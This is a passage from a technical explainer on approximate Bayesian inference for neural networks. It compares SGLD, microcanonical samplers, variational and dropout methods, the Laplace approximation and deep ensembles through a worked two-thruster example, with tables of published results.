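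A competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference ranked methods by how closely they reproduced HMC predictions in image recognition, medical imaging and regression. It drew hundreds of submissions, according to *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022). For regression, the published results use the Wasserstein distance, which for two Gaussians is √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²). For the engineer's untested command, the exact prediction and the single trained model's prediction both have mean 0, but their variances are 3 and 1, so the distance is √3 − 1, or 0.73. For the tested command it is 0.26.

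Thomas Möllenhoff and four teammates won the competition with a variational method, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) gives their agreement as 78.7% on CIFAR-10 and 88.4% on medical images. The second-placed entry had 77.8% and 89.0%. The competition required a different CIFAR-10 network, according to its site, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), so these scores aren't comparable with those in the ResNet-20 table. All the winning entries approximated several modes of the posterior. Since a variational method won, mean-field inference may have done poorly in the table more because it covers a single mode than because it uses optimisation.

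In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) argues for judging an approximation by the expected value of the decisions it leads to, an alternative to measuring its closeness to a reference. One of his test tasks is choosing which data to label next, which requires knowing where more data would help. Judging by decisions is more relevant for a planner, but the result depends on the chosen task as well as the quality of the approximation.

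### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced SGLD in 2011 to avoid a full pass over the data at every step. It estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, a random subset of n of the N records, and adds random noise:

w ← w + (ε/2)·[∇log p(w) + (N/n)·Σ ∇log p(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ, w)] + √ε·z

The sum runs over the mini-batch, and the factor N/n scales it so that, on average, it equals the sum over the whole log. The step size is ε, and z contains a new standard normal draw for each weight at every step. Without the last term, this would be ordinary mini-batch training with a penalty on large weights. The noise keeps the weights from settling at a peak, and as ε approaches 0, the chain's long-run distribution approaches the posterior.

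With a finite step size ε, the chain has a discretisation error, and SGLD has no accept-or-reject step to correct it. Mini-batches add a second error because their gradients differ from the full gradient. This difference adds variance proportional to ε², while the injected noise has variance ε, so smaller steps reduce both errors. Here are the exact long-run variances for the thruster model.

| Sampler | Epistemic variance, tested command | Epistemic variance, untested command |
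|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.286 | 2 |
| SGLD, ε = 0.1, all three trials per step | 0.346 | 2.05 |
| SGLD, ε = 0.1, one trial per step | 0.450 | 2.05 |
| SGLD, ε = 0.01, one trial per step | 0.300 | 2.01 |

The mini-batch error affects only the tested command. Both thrusters had the same setting in every trial, so a single-trial gradient has the same error for both weights, which disturbs their sum but not their difference. All variation in w1 − w2 therefore comes from the injected noise. With mini-batch noise alone, the prior would pull w1 − w2 to 0, and the chain would be as overconfident about the untested command as the single trained model.

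Smaller steps make the chain move more slowly. At ε = 0.1, each update reduces the influence of the old value of w1 − w2 by 5%, but at ε = 0.01 by only 0.5%. The engineer then needs about ten times as many updates for equally independent samples. In a deep network, a slow chain is also likely to stay near the mode where it began. Running several chains helps if they start in different places. A cyclical schedule can also help by repeatedly raising the step size so that the chain can move away, then lowering it to take samples. Stochastic gradient HMC adds momentum to the mini-batch updates, and with a cyclical schedule it came closest to the reference in the 2021 comparison.

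### Chains started from trained networks

A chain that starts from random weights may spend a long time in regions where the network fits the data badly. An alternative is to train several networks first and start a short chain from each. One such method, which its developers call a Bayesian deep ensemble, uses the No-U-Turn sampler, a form of HMC that sets its own trajectory length. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, replaced it with a faster sampler that Jakob Robnik and Uroš Seljak had developed outside deep learning. Its motion follows

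dw = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ)·[∇log p(w | D) / (d − 1) dt + η dW]

Here u is the direction of motion, a vector of length 1, d is the number of weights, and η dW is random noise of strength η. Multiplying by I − uuᵀ removes any change along u, so the gradient and the noise can change the chain's direction but not its speed. Unlike HMC, this sampler has the posterior as its long-run distribution for any η, even 0, if the steps are very small.

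Sommer's group also dropped the accept-or-reject step. The energy error of a move grows with the size of the network, so keeping the acceptance rate up would require ever smaller steps. Their tuning procedure picks a step size that keeps the energy error per weight small. This introduces a small bias but lets the chain move faster. Each chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, with two full-data gradients per step, so the user knows in advance that it will need 120,000 gradients. The No-U-Turn version needs about 1.1 million.

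Tests of the method used six small regression problems and a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. The table shows results for the two largest problems. Log predictive density is the average logarithm of the density the model gave to held-out outcomes, and higher is better. Sampling times do not include the time needed to train the ensemble.

| Problem and method | Root mean squared error | Log predictive density | Minutes |
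|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, deep ensemble | 0.251 | 0.390 | 5.7 |
| Bike sharing, No-U-Turn | 0.242 | 0.625 | 48.3 |
| Bike sharing, microcanonical | 0.236 | 0.645 | 5.4 |
| Protein, deep ensemble | 0.742 | −1.024 | 12.4 |
| Protein, No-U-Turn | 0.703 | −0.760 | 152.9 |
| Protein, microcanonical | 0.702 | −0.750 | 19.5 |

On these two problems, the microcanonical sampler was about as accurate as the No-U-Turn sampler and eight to nine times faster. It had a smaller speed advantage on the other problems and was slightly slower on the smallest one. Compared with a deep ensemble, both samplers improved the log predictive density much more than the squared error, so the gain was mostly in the uncertainty estimates.

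Sommer and colleagues then tested networks with up to 106,190 weights, more than the 43,200 in the dynamics model. On a set of clothing photographs, a network with 61,706 weights reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the deep ensemble. One of the film-review networks showed no improvement in accuracy or log predictive density.

The samples may still misrepresent the posterior, because the trained starting networks determine which modes the chains cover, and the method weights every chain equally. Suppose one mode holds 90% of the posterior probability and predicts 0 for an unfamiliar command, while another holds 10% and predicts 3. The variance between them should be 0.9 × 0.1 × 3² = 0.81, but with one chain in each mode, equal weighting gives 2.25. The result will be close to the posterior only if training finds the modes roughly in proportion to their probability, which the training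 procedure does not guarantee.

### Mini-batch noise in the microcanonical sampler

The microcanonical sampler works with any amount of injected noise, so mini-batch noise might be able to replace the injected noise. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, show that this works in the small-step limit if the mini-batch noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. If it isn't, the chain settles on a distribution other than the posterior. Real mini-batch noise is usually far from isotropic. The thruster log is an extreme case, with noise along w1 + w2 and none along w1 − w2.

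The bias here is the squared error in the estimated mean of w² divided by the variance of w², measured on test distributions with known answers. For a stretched Gaussian in ten dimensions with isotropic noise, the simple mini-batch version of the microcanonical sampler had a bias of 0.003, compared with 0.033 for SGLD. Under more realistic noise, which was uneven and correlated between weights, its bias rose to 0.502, above SGLD's 0.189.

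Their remedy is to rescale each weight by a running estimate of the noise in its gradient, which reduced the bias in the correlated case to 0.055. The method treats each weight separately because estimating the correlations between all the weights would take too much computation. It would do nothing for the two thrusters, since both weights have equally noisy gradients and the imbalance appears only in their sum and difference.

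On three regression problems, the rescaled sampler nearly matched the full-data version for the same number of passes over the data. A gap remained on a problem about the energy use of buildings, although the paper describes it as closed. The rescaled sampler's log predictive density there was 2.02, compared with 2.20 for the full-data version and 1.06 for stochastic gradient HMC.

The mini-batch sampler failed in a different way on larger networks. On a classifier with 428,000 weights, it diverged at every step size the group tried, with or without rescaling. They solved this by monitoring the energy error. The final version rejects any step whose error is above roughly the 98th percentile of recent errors and adjusts the step size as it runs. These changes keep the chain stable, but they don't make the long-run distribution exact, as the rejections in HMC do.

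With these changes, the sampler ran on two image classifiers, one with 11.2 million weights and one with 22 million. On the first, it reached 91.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91.40% for SGLD with a cyclical schedule and 89.95% for a deep ensemble. On the second, it had the best accuracy, 77.3% against the ensemble's 76.9%, and a better log predictive density, −0.77 against −0.99. The group judged these networks by their held-out predictions and had no full-data HMC run for comparison, so it remains unknown how closely the samples follow the posterior at this size.

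## Variational approximations and dropout

Variational inference replaces the long run of a Markov chain with an optimisation problem. The user chooses a family of distributions over the weights that is easy to sample from, such as Gaussians, and a training procedure looks for the member q of that family closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

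KL(q || p) = ∫ q(w) · log [q(w) / p(w | D)] dw

The divergence is 0 when q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. Computing it directly would require the unknown constant p(D). Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, sets out the standard way round this:

log p(D) = KL(q || p) + ELBO

ELBO = average of log p(D | w) over q − KL(q || prior)

Since log p(D) doesn't depend on q, any change to q that raises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO is high when weights drawn from q fit the logged data and q stays close to the prior. A program can estimate the ELBO from samples of q.

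The most common choice is the mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and treats the weights as independent. The Bayes by Backprop algorithm trains the network much like an ordinary one. At each step, it draws every weight as μ + σ·z, where z is standard normal, and adjusts μ and σ using the gradient of the ELBO. A dynamics model with 43,200 weights then has 86,400 numbers to train. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would need about 933 million for the covariances alone.

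### Why the fit comes out narrow

The divergence averages log(q/p) over q, where p is the posterior, so it counts only the weight settings to which q gives probability. The penalty is large if q covers a region where p is almost 0, but a region that q misses adds nothing, even if p is high there. Minimizing the divergence therefore favors a q that stays within regions where p is high.

Suppose a single weight has a posterior p with two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1. A Gaussian q that matches the posterior's overall mean of 0 and variance of 10 has a divergence KL(q || p) of 0.94, because it puts much of its probability between the peaks, where the posterior has little. A Gaussian that covers only the peak at 3 has a divergence of 0.69, so minimising KL(q || p) favours the single peak and gives a variance of 1. Minimising the opposite divergence, KL(p || q), would favour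 the broad Gaussian, but that divergence is an average over the posterior, so estimating it requires posterior samples that the user lacks.

The thruster posterior has only one peak, but a mean-field fit to it is still too narrow. If q gives the weights independent variances s1 and s2, the part of the divergence that depends on them is

½ · (4·s1 + 4·s2 − log s1 − log s2)

The 4s come from the diagonal of the posterior's precision matrix, and the minimum is at s1 = s2 = 1/4. This is the variance that w1 would have if the engineer already knew w2. The actual posterior variance of w1 is 4/7, or about 0.571. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) proves that a mean-field fit to a correlated Gaussian always understates the variance of each component.

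The mean-field epistemic variance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 for both commands. This is larger than the exact value of 0.286 for the tested command and only a quarter of the exact value of 2 for the untested one. The sum and difference of independent weights always have the same variance, so no mean-field distribution could get both commands right.

More data of the same kind makes the error worse. After n trials at (1, 1), the mean-field variance for either command is 2/(n + 1). A thousand further trials would reduce the variance for the untested command to 0.002, although they provide no information about that command.

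Many users also set the width of the prior by maximising the ELBO, which can add to the overconfidence. In a linear regression with 12 weights, Ober found that a full-covariance Gaussian recovered the true prior standard deviation of 0.155, while the mean-field version gave 0.092, making the prior variance nearly three times too small. Ober describes the damage in this example as slight, but the prior variance matters most for commands on which there are no data.

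One remedy is to give q a limited number of correlations. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, wrote software for Gaussians whose covariance is a diagonal matrix plus a few shared directions of variation. For the thrusters, a single shared direction, w1 − w2, is enough to represent the posterior exactly. But in their regression test with ten weights, adding directions did not reliably improve the fit. The divergence from the exact posterior, KL(p || q), was 3.19 for mean-field, 1.70 with one shared direction, 4.25 with four and 0.84 with ten. With ten directions the family contains the exact posterior, so a perfect optimiser would have reached 0.

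### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

A variational method can fail because its family of distributions contains no good approximation, or because training doesn't find one. Foong, Burt and colleagues separated these causes for ReLU networks in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). They asked whether a method can give low uncertainty near two clusters of data and high uncertainty in the gap between them. A vehicle's log has such a gap if it records fast forward and fast reverse runs but no slow manoeuvres.

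For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the mean-field family can't do this in some simple cases. Let p and q be two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a straight line through it, and let r be a point on that line closer to the origin than both. Then, for any mean-field Gaussian over the weights,

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the variance is 0.1 at each cluster, it can't exceed 0.2 at r. A better optimiser or a different prior would not raise this limit, because it applies to every member of the variational family.

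If the output weights are independent and the first-layer weights are fixed, the variance of the output is a constant plus a sum of terms Var(vᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ(x))², where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i and vᵢ is its output weight. Each term is convex in x (it curves upward), so the variance between two points can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points. Correlations between output weights would add negative terms and allow the variance to exceed this bound. The mean-field family also lets the first-layer weights vary, which loosens the bound to the sum of the two end variances.

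The missing bulge in uncertainty matters because the exact posterior appears to have one. Using 50 hidden units and two clusters of points in a plane, Foong and his co-authors compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network and found them almost indistinguishable. Both showed much more uncertainty in the gap than at the data, while the mean-field network was as confident in the gap as at the clusters.

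Two hidden layers remove the restriction in principle. Foong's group proved that a wide enough network of this depth, with a suitable mean-field distribution, can match any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily closely over a bounded region. In their construction, one unit carries the desired mean. Another outputs the square root of the desired variance h(x), and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so its contribution has variance h(x). The proof applies to each input separately and doesn't cover correlations between predictions at different inputs.

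Training did not find these distributions. Along the line joining the clusters, mean-field standard deviations were often about ten times smaller than those of the infinite-width posterior in the gap, and somewhat too large at the clusters. Adding layers did not help. When the group started training from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. This suggests that the objective is at least partly responsible for the failure.

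They also tested the effect on data collection, using 11,934 records from a naval propulsion dataset, each with 14 inputs. Each model started with 5 random records, then added the record it was most uncertain about, repeating this step 50 times. The table gives the root mean squared error on test records. Always predicting the average would score about 1. The table includes Monte Carlo dropout, which varies its predictions by randomly switching off parts of the network.

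| Method and choice of records | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width posterior, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Infinite-width posterior, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, most uncertain | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
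| Monte Carlo dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network did far worse with the records it selected than with random ones. It kept selecting records far from the origin and selected none from whole clusters near it. With four layers, it no longer did worse with its own selections, but it did not clearly do better either.

Farquhar and others have argued that depth makes the mean-field approximation less restrictive. Foong's group point out that this work tested accuracy on image benchmarks and closeness to the posterior in weight space, which differ from their own tests. The evidence from Foong's group comes from small regression problems with few inputs. A dynamics model of a simple vehicle is closer to those problems than to image recognition, though a model with dozens of state variables may have fewer gaps of this kind.

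### Monte Carlo dropout

Many networks already train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step to discourage the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Dropout is normally off during prediction. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network many times on the same input and treating the spread of the outputs as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This method needs only one trained network.

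They justified the method as variational inference. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) restate this argument in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* and extend it to networks that skip whole blocks of layers at random. Here q is the distribution over weights that random switching produces. Averaging the training loss over random switches estimates the data term of the ELBO, and weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) replaces the divergence from the prior. Müller et al. concede that this divergence is ill-posed. Dropout puts positive probability on single points in weight space, but a Gaussian prior gives any single point probability 0, so the ratio q/p has no finite value.

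Le Folgoc and colleagues reject the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. If each of P weights can be on or off, dropout allows at most 2 to the power P weight settings, all determined by a single set of trained weights. In their ten-weight regression, none of the 1,024 possible functions was the true one, so the method gave the true function a probability of 0. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since any finite set of samples from the exact posterior would also miss the true weights. Their more important objection is based on interpreting dropout as a different model, in which every weight has a random switch and the switches keep their prior probabilities whatever the data show.

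The thrusters make this easy to see. Suppose each thruster's weight stays on with probability 0.5 and the program doubles the weights that stay on, so that their average is unchanged. If both trained weights equal θ, each pass uses either 0 or 2θ for each weight. The squared error, averaged over trials and passes, is

(1.6 − 2θ)² + 2θ² + 2/3

The minimum is at θ = 0.533. A pass for the tested command then gives 0, 1.067 or 2.133 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which have a variance of 0.569. For the untested command, the values are −1.067, 0 and 1.067 with the same probabilities, so the variance is again 0.569. The mean prediction for the tested command is 1.067, well below the measured average of 1.6, because smaller weights reduce the error that the random switching causes.

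Repeating the trials changes none of these numbers as long as the measurements still average 1.6. Ian Osband and two colleagues objected in 2018 that, in a linear model with a fixed dropout rate and weight decay, the stated uncertainty doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Foong and colleagues add the qualification that a fixed prior requires weaker weight decay per record as the log grows, but this adjustment doesn't help here. With the penalty implied by the engineer's standard normal prior, the variance is 0.381 after three trials and rises towards 0.569 as she adds more.

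### Tuning or learning the dropout rate

Defenders of dropout can reply that 0.5 is an arbitrary choice and that users should adjust the rate to the problem. For the thrusters without weight decay, a keep probability of k gives both commands a variance of

5.12 · k(1 − k) / (1 + k)²

With k = 0.773 the variance is 0.286, the exact value for the tested command, but the untested command also gets 0.286 when it should get 2. No single rate can reach 2, because the formula peaks at 0.64, when k = 1/3. Separate rates for the two thrusters would still give both commands the same variance, since the switches are independent. If the engineer tuned the rate on held-out trials from her log, she wouldn't notice the problem, because all of those trials have both thrusters at 1.

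The program could also learn k from the data. If it only reduces the training error, it sets k to 1, which turns dropout off and leaves a variance of 0. Dropout stays random only if the objective includes the entropy of the switches, as the ELBO does for other choices of q. The table shows the result of adding this term and the prior's penalty, assuming the measurements average 1.6 after both 3 and 30 trials.

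| Method | Tested, 3 trials | Tested, 30 trials | Untested, 3 trials | Untested, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.286 | 0.033 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean-field | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.5 | 0.065 |
| Dropout, k = 0.5, no weight decay | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| Dropout, learned k | 0.21 | below 0.0001 | 0.21 | below 0.0001 |

Learning the dropout rate answers Osband's objection, since the variance now falls with more data. But the variance falls much too fast, and it also falls for the untested command.

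A deep network could in principle do better, since dropout would act on hidden units that might respond differently to the two commands. But suppose a ReLU unit computes max(0, a1 − a2). It would be active for the untested command, (1, −1), but output 0 in every trial, so weight decay would push its output weight towards 0, as with the border pixels of the digit images. Dropping the unit would then make little difference to the prediction for the untested command.

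### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network already trained to the MAP weights, the peak of the posterior. It places a Gaussian there and uses the curvature of −log p(w | D) as the precision matrix, so the variance is smaller in directions where the curvature is sharper. The method needs no second training run, but as *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes, it covers only one mode.

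The thruster posterior is exactly Gaussian, so the full Laplace approximation gives the correct variances of 0.286 and 2. For a deep network the full precision matrix is usually too large, and one smaller version keeps only its diagonal. For the thrusters, this version gives each weight a precision of 4 and both commands a variance of 0.5, the same as the mean-field answer. According to Foong and colleagues, David MacKay had noticed by 1992 that the Laplace approximation needed a full covariance matrix to show more uncertainty away from the data.

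The Gaussian can also extend into regions where a deep network fits badly, a problem that *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes as severe underfitting. For example, suppose a network outputs u·v·x and the data follow y = x. The weights u = v = 1 fit the data, and near this point the loss is flat in the direction that raises u and lowers v. A Gaussian that is wide in that direction may produce the sample u = 2 and v = 0, for which the output is always 0. The usual correction replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. In this example, the approximation is (u + v − 1)·x, which still equals x at the sampled point. However, the result can still change if the same function is written with differently scaled weights.

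### Do these methods update as Bayesian beliefs should?

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive together or one record at a time, and in any order. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested whether common approximations share such properties. They examined variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SGLD and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training. On synthetic regression and real image classification, these methods updated inconsistently and forgot old data when data arrived in stages.

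Mean-field inference has both faults in the thruster example. Suppose the engineer updates after each trial, using the latest mean-field distribution as her next prior. Her final prediction for the tested command is 1.64 if the measurements arrive in the order 0.6, 1.6, 2.6, and 1.24 if they arrive in reverse. The exact posterior gives 1.371 either way, because it weights each measurement by 2/7. The sequential mean-field updates give the first measurement a weight of 0.2 and the last 0.4, because each update discards the correlation introduced by the latest measurement.

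Pituk and colleagues also found violations of predictive coherence. A model is coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after updating on new data sampled from the model itself. If the engineer knows that any measurement she makes tomorrow will leave her mean prediction for the untested command unchanged and shrink her variance to one particular value, she should report that smaller variance today. Mean-field inference breaks this rule. Whatever the measurement, one more trial at (1, 1) would lower its variance for the untested command from 0.5 to 0.4 and leave the mean at 0.

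*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects the choice of new data. A common rule picks the trial expected to give the most information about a target prediction. That information can be calculated as the prediction's current entropy minus its expected entropy after the update, or as the mutual information between the new outcome and the target. The two are equal for a coherent model.

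With the untested command as the target, the entropy formula gives the mean-field model a gain of 0.034 from either a trial at (1, −1) or another trial at (1, 1), so it can't distinguish a useful experiment from a useless one. Mutual information gives 0.195 for the trial at (1, −1) and 0 for the repeat, because only the trial at (1, −1) would move the mean prediction. Reason's group saw the same pattern in a larger linear regression, where each model was used to choose 100 new points. Mean-field inference collected worse data with the entropy formula than with random choice, but it nearly matched exact Bayesian inference when it used mutual information.

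They then compared eight approximate models on 1,000 synthetic classification problems, including Laplace approximations, variational methods, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The two formulas led to different data choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and the rate was highest for Bayes by Backprop. On average, the entropy formula led to worse predictions for every model. A variant of the formula based on the KL divergence led to a different choice than mutual information in only 1% to 20% of decisions, so it may be a substitute that takes less computation when mutual information is hard to calculate.

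The loss from a wrong choice depended mainly on the model's accuracy, and the degree of incoherence did not predict it. Reason and colleagues also found that coherent models weren't necessarily accurate. Some version of TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables, had the best predictive score on seven of eight real datasets. On the classification datasets, TabPFN was at least about ten times as incoherent as the full Laplace approximation, which generally predicted less well.

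## Ensembles of independently trained networks

A deep ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from the spread of predictions across separately trained networks. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and two colleagues proposed the method in 2017. It needs no sampler and almost no change to an ordinary training program. In the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, its averaged predictions were closer to that reference than those of mean-field inference.

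1. Choose a network that outputs a mean and a noise variance for the next state.
2. Make M copies with different random starting weights. Train each copy on the whole log with the Gaussian loss, shuffling the records differently each time.
3. For a new state and action, average the M means and use the law of total variance to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

A deep network's loss is non-convex, so training runs with different starting weights and data orders usually end at different minima. Some of these minima differ only in the order of the hidden units, so they give identical predictions. Others fit the logged data about equally well but give different predictions elsewhere, and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty comes from those differences.

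### An ensemble for the two thrusters

The thruster loss is convex, but its minima form a line, so the starting weights determine which minimum training reaches. Suppose the engineer draws both starting weights from a standard normal distribution and uses gradient descent without weight decay. As before, each step changes both weights equally, so the sum w1 + w2 moves to 1.6 while the difference w1 − w2 does not change. A member that starts at (0.5, −0.3) ends at (1.2, 0.4), and one that starts at (−1, 0.6) ends at (0, 1.6). Both predict 1.6 for the tested command, but for the untested command the first predicts 0.8 and the second predicts −1.6.

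Across many members, the epistemic variance is 0 for the tested command and 2 for the untested one. The value of 2 matches the exact posterior only because the engineer drew the starting weights from her prior. In practice, people choose the scale of the starting weights to make training run smoothly, and few think of it as a belief about the system. The starting distribution is then an unstated prior, and it determines the epistemic variance wherever the data don't constrain the prediction.

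Weight decay removes even this disagreement. With the penalty that matches a standard normal prior, the loss has a single minimum, where both weights equal 0.686, and every member reaches it.

| Method | Epistemic variance, tested command | Epistemic variance, untested command |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.286 | 2 |
| Ensemble, starting variance 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ensemble, starting variance 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
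| Ensemble, starting variance 1, with weight decay | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes fully trained members, but the uncertainty the engineer reports would depend on when she stopped training. At a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay shrinks w1 − w2 by 1% per step, so the variance for the untested command is still 0.27 after 100 steps and falls below 0.0001 after 500.

Data order contributes little here. If each step uses one randomly chosen trial, with the same learning rate and no weight decay, w1 + w2 keeps fluctuating around 1.6 with a variance of about 0.007, but w1 − w2 does not fluctuate.

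These figures assume a very large ensemble. With five members, the law of total variance gives 1.6 on average for the untested command, because the spread is measured around the members' own mean. Dividing by 4 instead of 5 corrects the average to 2, but a five-member ensemble still has a 26% chance of giving an estimate below 1.

### Noise that every member fits

The variance of 0 for the tested command has a different cause. All the members train on the same three measurements, so they share the same error, even though three new trials would have produced a different average. Even if the engineer supplied the correct noise variance of 1, her one-standard-deviation interval would cover only 61% of new measurements, on average over repeated sets of three trials.

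More informative data can make the ensemble's variance estimates look worse. Suppose she adds three trials at (1, −1). The six trials now determine both weights, so without weight decay every member reaches the same solution. The ensemble's variance is then 0 for both commands, although the exact posterior variance is 0.286 for each.

*Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports the same behaviour in 50 networks fitted to noisy points from a sine curve. Networks without a hidden layer, which can only fit straight lines, all converged to the same line. Networks with hidden layers disagreed away from the data but showed almost no uncertainty near it, even though one point had been deliberately displaced to add noise. The exact posterior of an infinitely wide network showed visibly more uncertainty. Training each ensemble member on a resampled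 log restores some of the missing uncertainty, because the members then fit different noise.

### Averaging over modes

An ensemble can still be a rough form of Bayesian averaging. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) sets out the assumptions this requires. If weight decay is treated as a Gaussian prior, each trained member sits at a local peak of the posterior. Replacing the posterior with equal point masses at these peaks reduces the posterior predictive to the formulas of the 2017 recipe. Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that the posterior concentrates near the best-fitting weights, which would make trained members resemble samples from it.

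This account works best when the posterior has many narrow peaks that correspond to different predictions. It fails for the thrusters, whose posterior has one broad peak. All the ensemble members end up at the top of that peak, so the ensemble captures none of the peak's width.

Hoffmann and Elster's remedy is to replace each point mass with a Gaussian over the last-layer weights and choose its variance by maximising the ELBO after training. The thruster model has only one layer, so the Gaussian covers both weights. Each weight gets a variance of 1/4, which gives each command an epistemic variance of 0.5. These are the same variances that mean-field gives, because a Gaussian with the same width in every direction can't represent the correlation between the weights.

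### The limit of very wide networks

In infinitely wide networks, researchers can calculate an ensemble's variance exactly and compare it with the posterior's. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, restate the result, which is due to Jaehoon Lee and others. It uses two functions of a pair of inputs. The first, κ(x, x′), is the covariance between the outputs of a randomly initialised network at x and x′. The second is the neural tangent kernel,

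Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f is the slope of the output with respect to all the weights. It measures how much a training step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x. In the infinite-width limit, Θ is the same for every random start and stays constant during training.

Take a log with a single record, an input X with outcome y. Gradient descent without weight decay corrects the starting function f₀ until it passes through y:

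trained output at x = f₀(x) + r · (y − f₀(X)), with r = Θ(x, X) / Θ(X, X)

ensemble variance at x = κ(x, x) + r² · κ(X, X) − 2r · κ(x, X)

Suppose that κ is 1 for each input with itself and 0.6 between the two inputs, and that Θ is 2 for the training input with itself and 1.5 between the two. Then r is 0.75 and the ensemble variance is 0.66. The exact posterior variance is 0.64 if the outcome has no noise and 0.82 if the noise variance is 1. The ensemble variance differs from 0.64 because gradient descent spreads the correction according to Θ, whereas Bayes' rule uses κ. It differs more from 0.82 because the networks fit the noisy outcome exactly.

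For the thruster model, κ and Θ are the same function, a1·a1′ + a2·a2′. The ensemble variances of 0 and 2 therefore equal the posterior variances in the limit as the noise variance approaches 0. In a deep network the two functions differ because training also changes the earlier layers. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) corrected this mismatch in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* by adding a fixed random function to each member. In the wide limit, the resulting ensemble can be interpreted as a posterior, and they proved that its predictions are more conservative than those of a plain ensemble.

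An ordinary dynamics model with 200 units per layer is far from this limit. Its hidden features change during training, so Θ changes too, and the formula may predict the model's variance poorly.

### Starting weights and basins of attraction

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, don't need infinite width. They treat training as an optimisation over a whole distribution Q of weight settings, with the objective

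average of ℓ(w) over Q + λ · KL(Q || prior)

where ℓ is the training loss. If ℓ is −log p(D | w) and λ is 1, this is the ELBO with its sign reversed, and the best Q is the exact posterior. One can minimise it by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, applied to a large set of particles (complete weight settings). If λ is 0, each particle simply follows the slope of its own loss. This is how a deep ensemble trains, so plain ensembles correspond to the objective without its prior term.

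Each member then ends at the minimum whose basin of attraction contains its starting weights. For a loss with countably many minima, Wild and colleagues proved that the long-run share of members at each minimum equals the share of the starting distribution in that basin. Posterior probability doesn't affect these shares. In the earlier example of two modes that predict 0 and 3, the second had 10% of the posterior probability, and the correct variance between them was 0.81. If 40% of starting settings lead to the second mode, the ensemble's variance will approach 0.4 × 0.6 × 3² = 2.16 as members are added, and longer training won't change this.

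Wild's group concluded that plain ensembles are not a Bayesian procedure, but showed that adding Langevin noise and a pull towards the prior makes the members converge to the correct distribution. This correction did not consistently improve held-out likelihood across eight small regression problems. Plain ensembles did best on three, ensembles with noise on three, and ensembles with both noise and repulsion between members on two.

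They explain this with a toy loss that has 2,000 minima. When they trained 20 members on it, 16 ended up alone in a minimum, and the noise and repulsion hardly moved any of them. With so few members, the limiting distribution makes little practical difference. The proof does show that enlarging the ensemble will not make it converge to the posterior.

### An empirical Bayes reading

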